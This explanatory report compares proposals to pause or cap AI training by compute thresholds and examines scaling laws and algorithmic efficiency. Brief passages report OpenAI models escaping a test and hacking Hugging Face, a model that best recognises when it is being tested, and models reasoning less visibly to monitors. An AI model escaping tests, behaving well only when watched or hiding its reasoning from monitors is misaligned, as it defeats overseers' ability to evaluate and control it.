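The most detailed plan for a halt, a draft treaty from November 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's extra duties begin. Other well-known calls for a halt give no figure. Some set the limit by comparison with an existing model, and others leave the number to negotiators. Anthropic delayed a pretraining run in November 2026, but it cited security and safety work rather than the run's size.

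### The first calls

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked all AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time. The signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included every key developer, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of a bill to ban the construction of new AI data centres, quotes this demand.

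The letter's phrase "more powerful" refers to ability, which a laboratory cannot measure before training, so developers would have needed a proxy such as compute to apply the letter in advance. OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's training compute, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. A limit at that level would have missed some models the letter covered, because a developer with better algorithms could have trained a more powerful model than GPT-4 with less compute.

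Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the letter asked for too little. In TIME that month, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train a model. The ceiling would fall over the years as algorithms improved, but he gave no starting figure for it.

A proposal posted on the forum LessWrong sets two thresholds. Above the lower "Frontier" threshold, government inspectors would monitor a training run in real time and could pause it if the model looked dangerous. Above the higher "Horizon" threshold, a run would be illegal unless a supermajority of an expert board found its safety measures adequate and every participating government agreed. Both thresholds would rise slightly every day to avoid a sudden jump in capability when a pause ended, but the board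 could lower them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient.

The design leaves both numbers open but sets strict rules for counting compute. A run's total would include the compute used for its base model and for any model that generated its training data, going back to September 2021. A student model's total would therefore include all of its teacher's compute, which the European Commission does not count.

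### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a complete treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want to postpone superintelligence until developers know how to give it aims that are safe for people, and they think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and either could veto changes to the rules.

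The treaty would treat training runs differently according to their size:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No permission needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

In the middle band, a government would have to report each run before it started and give the coalition's technical body access to all the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities.

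A limit of 10^24 FLOP is far below the frontier. DeepSeek-V3 used about three times that much training compute, and Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times as much. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars, so the ban would affect many companies besides the largest. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The treaty obliged the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

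The draft would let people keep using every model that existed when the treaty took effect, including those above the limit. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using those models, but the authors think governments can stop large modifications, which the lower limit on post-training is meant to do.

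That lower limit of 10^23 FLOP is strict. For Llama 3.1 405B, the European rule for modified models begins to apply only at about 130 times as much compute. The limit would still leave room for improvement, because it is about 0.26% of Llama's original training compute, and the method that Pistillo and Vill​alobos mention greatly improved some results at percentages in that range.

The technical body could permit larger runs for purposes it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology. This exemption could allow a harmless weather model, but officials would have to judge each case, which a compute limit was supposed to avoid.

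### Why MIRI uses FLOP

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but like other advocates of a halt, they limit compute because capability tests may come too late. MIRI adds that a developer could cross a capability limit by accident.

MIRI accepts most of the usual criticisms of compute thresholds, including that better data and algorithms can make up for fewer FLOP. It proposes to address this by stopping algorithms from improving. If every developer has to use the methods that existed when the treaty began, FLOP should track capability better than it does today.

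MIRI calls its proposed limits a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is too little to train a superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the treaty. It is also betting that 10^22 FLOP would still be too little for developers using illegal new methods. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, so MIRI set the limits well below the frontier and expects negotiators to revise them.

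### The ban on research

The treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways of training models outside monitored facilities
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they consider it necessary because, on past trends, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold each year. A fixed limit would therefore allow steadily more capable models, and eventually ordinary consumer computers could train dangerous ones.

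To enforce the ban, inspectors would check the code of monitored runs against a list of approved techniques and treat any new technique as evidence of illegal research. American and Chinese officials would also interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. The authors estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

This is the least proven part of the plan because people are harder to monitor than chips, yet the compute limit depends on it. The paper cites the US law that makes some information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produces it. But it acknowledges that much of the relevant AI knowledge is already spread across private companies, and it offers such precedents as evidence that a rule is feasible, not that it would work.

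### Enforcing, changing and ending the treaty

Countries would have to keep any cluster faster than 16 H100 chips in a monitored facility. Members would first use measures such as sanctions against violators, including countries outside the treaty, and could sabotage or bomb data centres as a last resort. A country could withdraw after a year's notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

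The head of the technical body could change the compute limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

The treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest some conditions for lifting the restrictions: researchers would need a record of solving alignment problems over several years, experts would have to agree that their methods work, and governments would need strong controls on misuse. Development might then resume in one globally monitored project. Scher and colleagues leave the details open, including what evidence would end the halt.

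They acknowledge that under such a treaty the world would lose some benefits of AI, governments could abuse their new surveillance powers, and the United States would give up its lead. They also say that the political will for the treaty does not exist. They would accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the chance far lower, or who expects companies to solve alignment in time, has much less reason to accept them.

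The proposed treaty would leave inference mostly unrestricted because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence by much. The proposal holds that governments must control inference as well as training once models can do so. In November 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. The estimate covers only one company, whose research was unrestricted, but it makes the treaty's permission to keep using existing models look riskier than it did in 2025.

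### The Compute Pause Button and AI 2040

Al Ramiah and colleagues, including Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, propose a "Compute Pause Button" that would temporarily halt training above a compute threshold, partly by building limits into chips. They mention that regulatory proposals often cite 10^25 FLOP. Koopmanschap, who co-wrote the paper, and Barten later listed the same figure as the plan's strict threshold.

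MIRI would try to prevent better algorithms, while Al Ramiah and colleagues would have experts revise the threshold, guided by broad capability tests. If a model matched the previous best performance with less compute, the experts could adjust the threshold to reflect the saving. This would interfere less with research than MIRI's plan, but the experts would learn of a more efficient method only after somebody had used it. Because capability tests are imprecise, Al Ramiah and colleagues would also add a substantial safety margin.

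The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published an international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, then proposed measures that the United States could begin on its own and later extend to other countries. Their simplest option is a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, including those companies use only internally. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their compute on serving outside customers.

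When the pause ended, companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research. The remaining 5% would cover everything else, including experiments and training more capable models. The government would adjust these shares as it measured how fast capabilities were rising.

Limiting a company's share of compute does more to slow research than limiting the size of single runs, but less to prevent one very large model. Suppose a company owns a million H100s and uses the whole 5% it is allowed for one training run, at 40% of peak speed. The run would reach about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, 150 times MIRI's limit. But the company would have no compute left for other experiments, whereas under a limit on single runs it could carry out any number of smaller ones.

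The group does not see its international plan and MIRI's treaty as rivals. Lifland names both as examples of a deal the United States could try to negotiate with China after pausing its own research.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that sets its limit by capability. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives no compute figure. It defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

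The bill would ban such systems and pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, reports that it would also outlaw any system with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI, so Reason argues that the bill would make it illegal to develop or possess current models.

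If that reading is right, the bill goes further than MIRI's treaty, which would leave existing models in use. Developers would also have less warning, because they may not know in advance whether a model will "greatly accelerate" research. But a company could not escape the bill by building a dangerous model with less compute.

### What companies have done

Several companies have promised to stop in some circumstances. When Sanders announced the bill, his Senate office quoted pledges by Meta to "stop development" and by OpenAI to "halt further development" if they could not operate their technology safely. Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause scaling or delay new models if they outpaced its safeguards. Each pledge applies when the technology exceeds the company's ability to control it. The office complained that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep its pledge.

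Later that month, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

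Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and better protection against parameter theft than it had at the time. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage announcing the delay, which does not mention the size of the training run.

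Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the figure may be slightly higher. Research at Anthropic continued during the delay, so the company could keep finding improvements for its next run. The estimate comes from a forecasting model and concerns a single short delay, so it can't show what a lasting compute limit would achieve. But it supports MIRI's view that stopping large runs does little if research continues.

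Outsiders also have trouble telling a safety delay from an ordinary gap between runs. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its chips for post-training. Another replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a false public claim. Neither offered evidence about how Anthropic was using its chips.

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that "advances the frontier" before using that model to research more capable ones. Lifland expects this to matter more than the six-week delay. If Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. This trigger, too, depends on the model's capabilities rather than the compute used to train it.

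### The proposals compared

| Proposer | Date | Number | Response | Conditions for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's open letter | March 2023 | None; "more powerful than GPT-4" | Pause training of such systems | At least six months must pass |
| Yudkowsky | March 2023 | None; a ceiling that falls over time | Ban larger runs worldwide | None; the moratorium is indefinite |
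| Two-threshold design on LessWrong | About 2023 | None; "Frontier" and "Horizon" thresholds | Inspect runs above the lower threshold; ban those above the higher one | Thresholds rise daily; experts and governments can approve exceptions |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | September 2025 | 10^25 FLOP, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | Block larger runs, partly through the chips | Experts revise the threshold |
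| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | November 2025 | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for post-training existing models; approval from 10^22 | Ban larger runs and restrict research | Proven alignment methods, expert consensus and controls on misuse |
| Lifland and colleagues | August 2026 | No limit on single runs; for example, 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety | Pause capability gains, then ration compute | Compute shares replace the pause |
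| Sanders and Casar | September 2026 | None in their summary | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development | A new agency has rules and a review process |
| Anthropic, for its own model | November 2026 | None | Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | Better security and alignment |

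## Does more training compute still mean a more capable and more dangerous model?

More training compute reliably produces a more capable model when one developer scales up one method. Compute is a much poorer guide to how models from different companies or years compare. Capability is an even poorer guide to danger, because harm also depends on what data a model learned from, how its developer trained it to behave and who uses it.

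### What scaling laws show

Researchers find a scaling law by training many small models with the same method and the same kind of data, at different amounts of compute. They plot loss against compute, fit a curve and extend it to larger runs. The curve usually has this form:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−α)

The floor exists because nobody can predict text perfectly. With the Chinchilla paper's α of about 0.15, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 29%, and each hundredfold increase halves it.

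These returns diminish steeply, but regularly enough for developers to plan by them. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

The curve applies only to the method and data that produced it. Chinchilla shows how much the method matters. DeepMind trained it with about as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. Chinchilla did better on nearly every test, even though a compute limit would have treated the two models the same.

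Some abilities also get worse with scale, though these are exceptions to the general trend. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policymakers' guide from the Canadian AI developer Cohere, cites research on tasks where performance fell as training compute rose.

### Comparing companies and years

Comparing models from different companies doesn't isolate the effect of compute, because data quality, model design and post-training also differ. Cohere gives the example of Falcon 180B, a model from Abu Dhabi that scored below Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in parameters, because Meta trained its model on far more text. Falcon's 180 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion tokens come to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Llama's 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens come to 7.2 × 10^23. Meta still got a better model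 with about a fifth of the compute, seven months later.

Another of Cohere's examples is weaker. Its own Aya 23 8B beat BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters. But BLOOM's developers trained it on only about 0.37 trillion tokens, using roughly half as much compute as the small Llama model required. This is better evidence against counting parameters than against counting compute.

For more recent models, the most useful measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* still called training compute a useful proxy for capability because of its link with benchmark results.

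Reasoning models have weakened the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI finds that the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first of them appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about 4.6-fold a year, so the older trend of 6 points a year equals about 9 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, by a rough calculation, the 37-point gain would have taken more than 10,000 times as much compute. If the starting point were 10^25 FLOP, a training run that large would take a cluster of 100,000 H100s about 80 years.

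Extra training compute may still explain part of the gain. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to earlier results and checked how well each predicted later ones. On three of four measures, including the ECI, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. But developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the same time, and Epoch AI could not separate their effects. Most rules count the compute used for reinforcement learning as training compute, but not the compute used for inference.

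The three measures on which progress accelerated focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. The fourth, which showed no acceleration, gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. So the relation between compute and capability may have changed less for other kinds of work.

Nobody outside the leading laboratories can work out how closely compute tracks the ECI for the newest models, because the laboratories keep their training compute secret. Even for 2023, Epoch AI had compute figures for only 44 of 70 notable base models. Estimates fill the gaps, but in December 2026 many of the estimates for Claude turned out to have been too high.

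### Anthropic's disclosure about 10^26

On 4 December Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people generally overestimate the compute used to train its models. According to McCandlish, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement, adds that McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

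McCandlish clarified in a later post, reported by backslashN, that the figure covers reinforcement learning and other post-training as well as pretraining. It can therefore be compared with the threshold in SB 53. The total under EU rules could be higher because they include private synthetic data.

The word "most" allows for exceptions, and those may be the most important models. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong user replying to backslashN, points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. Nesov thinks Opus 5.5 probably did too. These are guesses, since Anthropic has not published a figure for each model. Nesov's earlier estimate of about 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models now looks too high for at least some of them.

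The statement also covers only models that Anthropic has released. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's essay, Anthropic had two unreleased models by November that scored higher than Fable 5.2 on its own version of the ECI. The stronger one scored 186, compared with 179 for Fable 5.2. Either could have used far more than 10^26 FLOP.

Even with these exceptions, the disclosure seriously weakens the case for a limit at 10^26. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, when the best ECI scores were around 145. Any model that advanced the frontier in 2026 had to beat GPT-5's score of 150, and some Claude models did so using no more than 10^26. The limit would therefore have stopped Grok-3 but allowed more capable models a year later.

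Kaplan goes further, arguing, according to 机器之心, that a company that put no limit on the pace of its research might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP on a single run. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all need so much of it. If that is right, a company's total compute may be a better guide to its progress than the size of its largest run. This supports Lifland and colleagues' proposal to ration a company's research compute.

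How much a limit at 10^26 FLOP would still achieve depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities need. Nesov supposes that Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods found since then have cut the requirement by about two-thirds. Matching Fable 5 would then take about 10^26, and a limit at that level would keep models at roughly the June 2026 standard until someone found the next improvement. backslashN is more worried about international plans such as *AI 2040: Plan A*, which would publish better algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. Inspectors would have to watch more clusters as frontier models came to need less compute. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten months.

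Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point for reporting rules when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to bring more Claude models under regulation, which implies that a good number of them fall between the two figures. The usual worry had been that a threshold would cover too many developers. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, warned that more and more developers would cross California's threshold and noted that a state agency must review the definition every year.

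One incident may already show the harm of setting a threshold too high. OpenAI's models escaped a test and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and the company then asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). Pho reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026) that the law had not covered the attack. McCandlish blames reliance on the compute threshold. This claim is weaker evidence than Anthropic's statement about its own models, because Anthropic has no access to other companies' training figures.

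### Does a more capable model do more harm?

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research laboratory, published a detailed critique of compute thresholds in July 2024, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues, among other things, that better data, better model designs and work done after pretraining can all improve a model without a matching rise in compute. Events since then have mostly supported this argument.

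The rest of the argument, as Cohere summarises it, is that a model's risk also depends on its training data, the setting in which people use it and the effort its developer puts into safety. A FLOP count measures none of these, so a threshold may bring heavy scrutiny to large models that are no more dangerous than smaller ones, encourage developers to stay under the limit instead of making their models safer, and draw safety staff away from harms that are already happening.

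Cohere compares compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors treat a baby as at risk. Doctors know how low weight relates to illness because they have records of many births. Regulators have no such record for AI models, and they could not collect one for a permanent loss of control, the disaster that advocates of a halt fear most. The comparison shows that nobody has tested the link between compute and catastrophe, not that there is no link.

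Cohere sells AI models, so it has a commercial interest in which ones regulators supervise. But the argument partly conflicts with that interest, since it implies that smaller models like Cohere's may need more attention. The guide's claim that existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds then in force was doubtful even in 2024, because by Epoch AI's estimate GPT-4 had already passed the European one.

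Hooker's factors mostly affect how likely a model is to cause harm, while capability affects how much harm it could cause. A model that cannot find flaws in software cannot break into a power grid, however carelessly its developer trained it. Capability therefore still matters, though Hooker's critique is a good reason not to rank similar models by compute.

Narrow biological models are the clearest case of models that can be dangerous without being very large. They learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, and people worry that someone could use one to design a more harmful virus. President Biden's executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for them, a thousand times lower than its general one.

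Evo 2, which the nonprofit Arc Institute released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. By the usual formula, that took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^25 would allow the model, while MIRI's limit of 10^24 would ban it unless officials granted an exemption. Its developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of the training data to make the model less useful for designing them. Adding those viruses back would hardly change the compute but could greatly increase the risk.

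How much this counts against a compute limit depends on the limit's purpose. A DNA model can't make plans or escape from its developers, so a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence can reasonably leave it to other laws. If the aim is to prevent engineered pandemics, a limit designed around large language models would miss some of the most relevant systems.

More capable models may also behave better. Kaplan used automated tests for misaligned behaviour to compare four Claude models that had gone through post-training together. 机器之心 reports that the scores, where lower is better, fell as the models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan attributes this to stronger pretrained models generalising better from their alignment training.

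Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best of the four at recognising that it was being tested. A model that behaves well only when it notices a test would also score well. Larger models can also be harder to monitor. OpenAI has found that as pretraining loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Even if the larger models misbehave less often, each failure could do more damage, so the scores do not show whether total risk rises or falls with size.

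### Do new dangers still appear first in the largest runs?

Defenders of compute thresholds have a strong reply even if they accept much of this. A threshold doesn't have to rank every model by danger if unfamiliar abilities tend to appear first in the largest runs. Cohere notes that the European Commission justified its threshold this way, on the grounds that the capabilities of models above it were "not yet well enough understood".

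Evidence from 2026 suggests that dangerous abilities appear at the frontier first and spread later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) scored about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Bogaart and colleagues describe another controlled test, in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 used security patches that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each. A halt at the frontier could therefore have delayed such abilities everywhere, but once a frontier model had them, anyone could download a similar model only about half a year later.

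The most capable model is not always the largest, however. On Anthropic's version of the ECI, Fable 5.1 scored 174.6 in August. Opus 5.5, from a smaller line of models, scored 177.4 in September, and Fable 5.2 retook the lead in November with 179.4. Newer methods mattered more than size for about two months, until Anthropic further improved the larger line as well.

The reply therefore works best for models built at about the same time with similar methods, where the largest is still the most likely to do something new. This gives regulators good reason to examine each year's largest training runs. There is little reason to expect a fixed compute threshold to mark where danger begins, because next year's most dangerous model may need less compute than this year's harmless ones. Scaling laws hold only while methods stay the same, which supports MIRI's argument for restricting research as well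 as compute.

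## How fast do better algorithms make a fixed limit out of date?

As algorithms and data improve, developers need less compute each year to reach a given capability, so a fixed limit allows better models over time. Most recent estimates of this yearly reduction range from threefold to twentyfold. A capability that takes 100 times the permitted compute today would fit under the limit in about four years at the threefold rate, or about 18 months at the twentyfold rate.

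Two models from 2025 show how quickly better algorithms can make a fixed limit out of date. In February xAI released Grok 3, trained with an estimated 10^26 FLOP or more. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which MIRI estimates took about 5 × 10^24. They score almost the same on Epoch AI's capability index, 138.7 and 139.6, yet a limit of 10^25 would have stopped Grok 3 and allowed gpt-oss-120b. The usual pace is probably slower than this pair suggests, because many people think xAI used extra compute to make up for inefficient methods, and OpenAI may have trained gpt-oss-120b on the outputs of a larger model.

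### How researchers estimate the yearly gain

One training method is twice as efficient as another if it gets the same result with half the compute. Multiplying a run's actual FLOP by this efficiency gain gives its effective compute, the compute the older method would have needed. The effects of better methods are hard to separate from those of bigger training runs because developers have usually introduced both together.

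*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition model from 2012, had halved about every 16 months.

For language models, the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered the scores of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on tests of text prediction. They then took the Chinchilla scaling law, in which loss depends on the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*, and let each parameter and token count for more every year:

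loss = A / (*N* × e^(*at*))^α + B / (*D* × e^(*bt*))^β

Here *t* is time in years, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which developers get more out of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to *N* × *D*, so effective compute grows by a factor of e^(*a* + *b*) each year.

The fitted model implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, which is about a 2.7-fold gain each year and is usually rounded to threefold. The 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months corresponds to yearly gains of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The estimate covers only pretraining and stops in 2023. It also assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false and could bias the result a lot in either direction.

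Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a capability score. They combined 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using an early version of the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Their model of progress is simple:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

The slope *k* measures how much extra compute helps when the method stays the same. It averaged 0.168 across three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because Meta trained several sizes in each generation with one recipe. The other term, *b*, represents the quality of the method, and it rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. To match one year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would need e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about six times, as much compute.

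That sixfold figure depends on only twelve Llama models. The estimate is fourfold using only the second generation and twentyfold using only the third, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The paper's alternative methods produced central estimates between roughly threefold and twentyfold.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both papers, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. Other estimates are lower. In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes an estimate, based on the price of running open-weight models, that the price of a given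 score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year after allowing for cheaper hardware. This is close to the 2024 estimate for pretraining, although it measures the cost of using a model rather than making one.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives the highest estimate. It tracks the least compute anyone has used to reach each score on a set of benchmarks. From 2023 to 2025 that minimum fell 16-fold a year at the median score level and nearly 60-fold a year on a weighted average. MIRI forecast a twentyfold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

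*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* reports results for single score levels that range from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that this spread shows the method is unreliable, that newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of their compute from training to inference. But the reader agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress and predicted a roughly 13-fold fall in one case.

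Catching up is easier than going first, because once somebody has built a model, others know it is possible, may learn how it works and can train on its outputs. MIRI's high rate therefore describes how fast the compute needed for existing capabilities would fall below a limit. It is a weaker guide to capabilities that nobody has reached, because a halt would leave no larger model to copy.

### How long a limit would last

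Suppose a capability takes *C* FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor of *g* every year. After *t* years the capability takes *C* / *g*^*t*. Setting this equal to the limit *L* and solving for *t* gives the time until developers can reach the capability legally:

years = log(*C* / *L*) / log(*g*)

| Basis for the yearly gain | *g* | Years for a tenfold drop | Years for a hundredfold drop |
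|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| Epoch AI's 2026 review | 10 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| MIRI's forecast for catching up | 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

The formula uses the logarithm of *g*, which reduces the effect of uncertainty in *g*. Across Ho's whole interval, from twofold to fiftyfold, a hundredfold drop takes between 1.2 and 6.6 years, so a fixed limit would not hold for decades at any rate in that range. *C*, the compute that a dangerous capability takes today, is the larger unknown.

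To keep the permitted capability constant, regulators would have to divide the limit by *g* every year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the schedule would be:

| Years after the start | *g* = 3 | *g* = 6 | *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 10^23 |

If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a limit that began at 10^26 would have to fall below MIRI's 10^24 within three years to keep pace. A timetable written in advance would become less accurate each year if it assumed the wrong rate. If regulators assumed a sixfold gain, after three years the limit would be eight times too strict if the real gain was threefold, and almost five times too loose if it was tenfold. Regulators would need fresh measurements to correct the limit, and these would be hard to get if companies kept their training compute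 secret.

Better algorithms would start to weaken a fixed limit before the treaty took effect. MIRI expects its agreement to take one or two years to come into force. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would by then match one that takes between 6 × 10^24 and 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP now. The upper figure is about what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

Better algorithms also make unmonitored clusters more useful. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the largest cluster its treaty would leave unmonitored, would take 730 days to perform 10^24 operations. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years the same chips could match the results of a 10^24-operation run today in about 20 days.

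### Who benefits from better algorithms

A more efficient method lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, or a higher capability with the same compute. Epoch AI's review shows both effects on one graph of capability against compute.

The first effect is that more people can develop a given capability. A model that only a few companies could afford to train becomes affordable to hundreds, then to small groups unknown to regulators. In the review's example, novices might first get help with biological weapons from a frontier model and soon afterwards have enough compute to train such a model themselves.

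The second effect helps the leaders. Without a limit, they combine better methods with larger runs and stay ahead of those catching up. Under a limit, they could still use better methods but not larger runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* allows a rough estimate of how much progress would continue. Frontier models improved by 0.55 units a year on its scale, about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. With training compute held constant, better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5). If the figure is 0.3, a limit set at today's largest run would slow frontier progress by a little under half.

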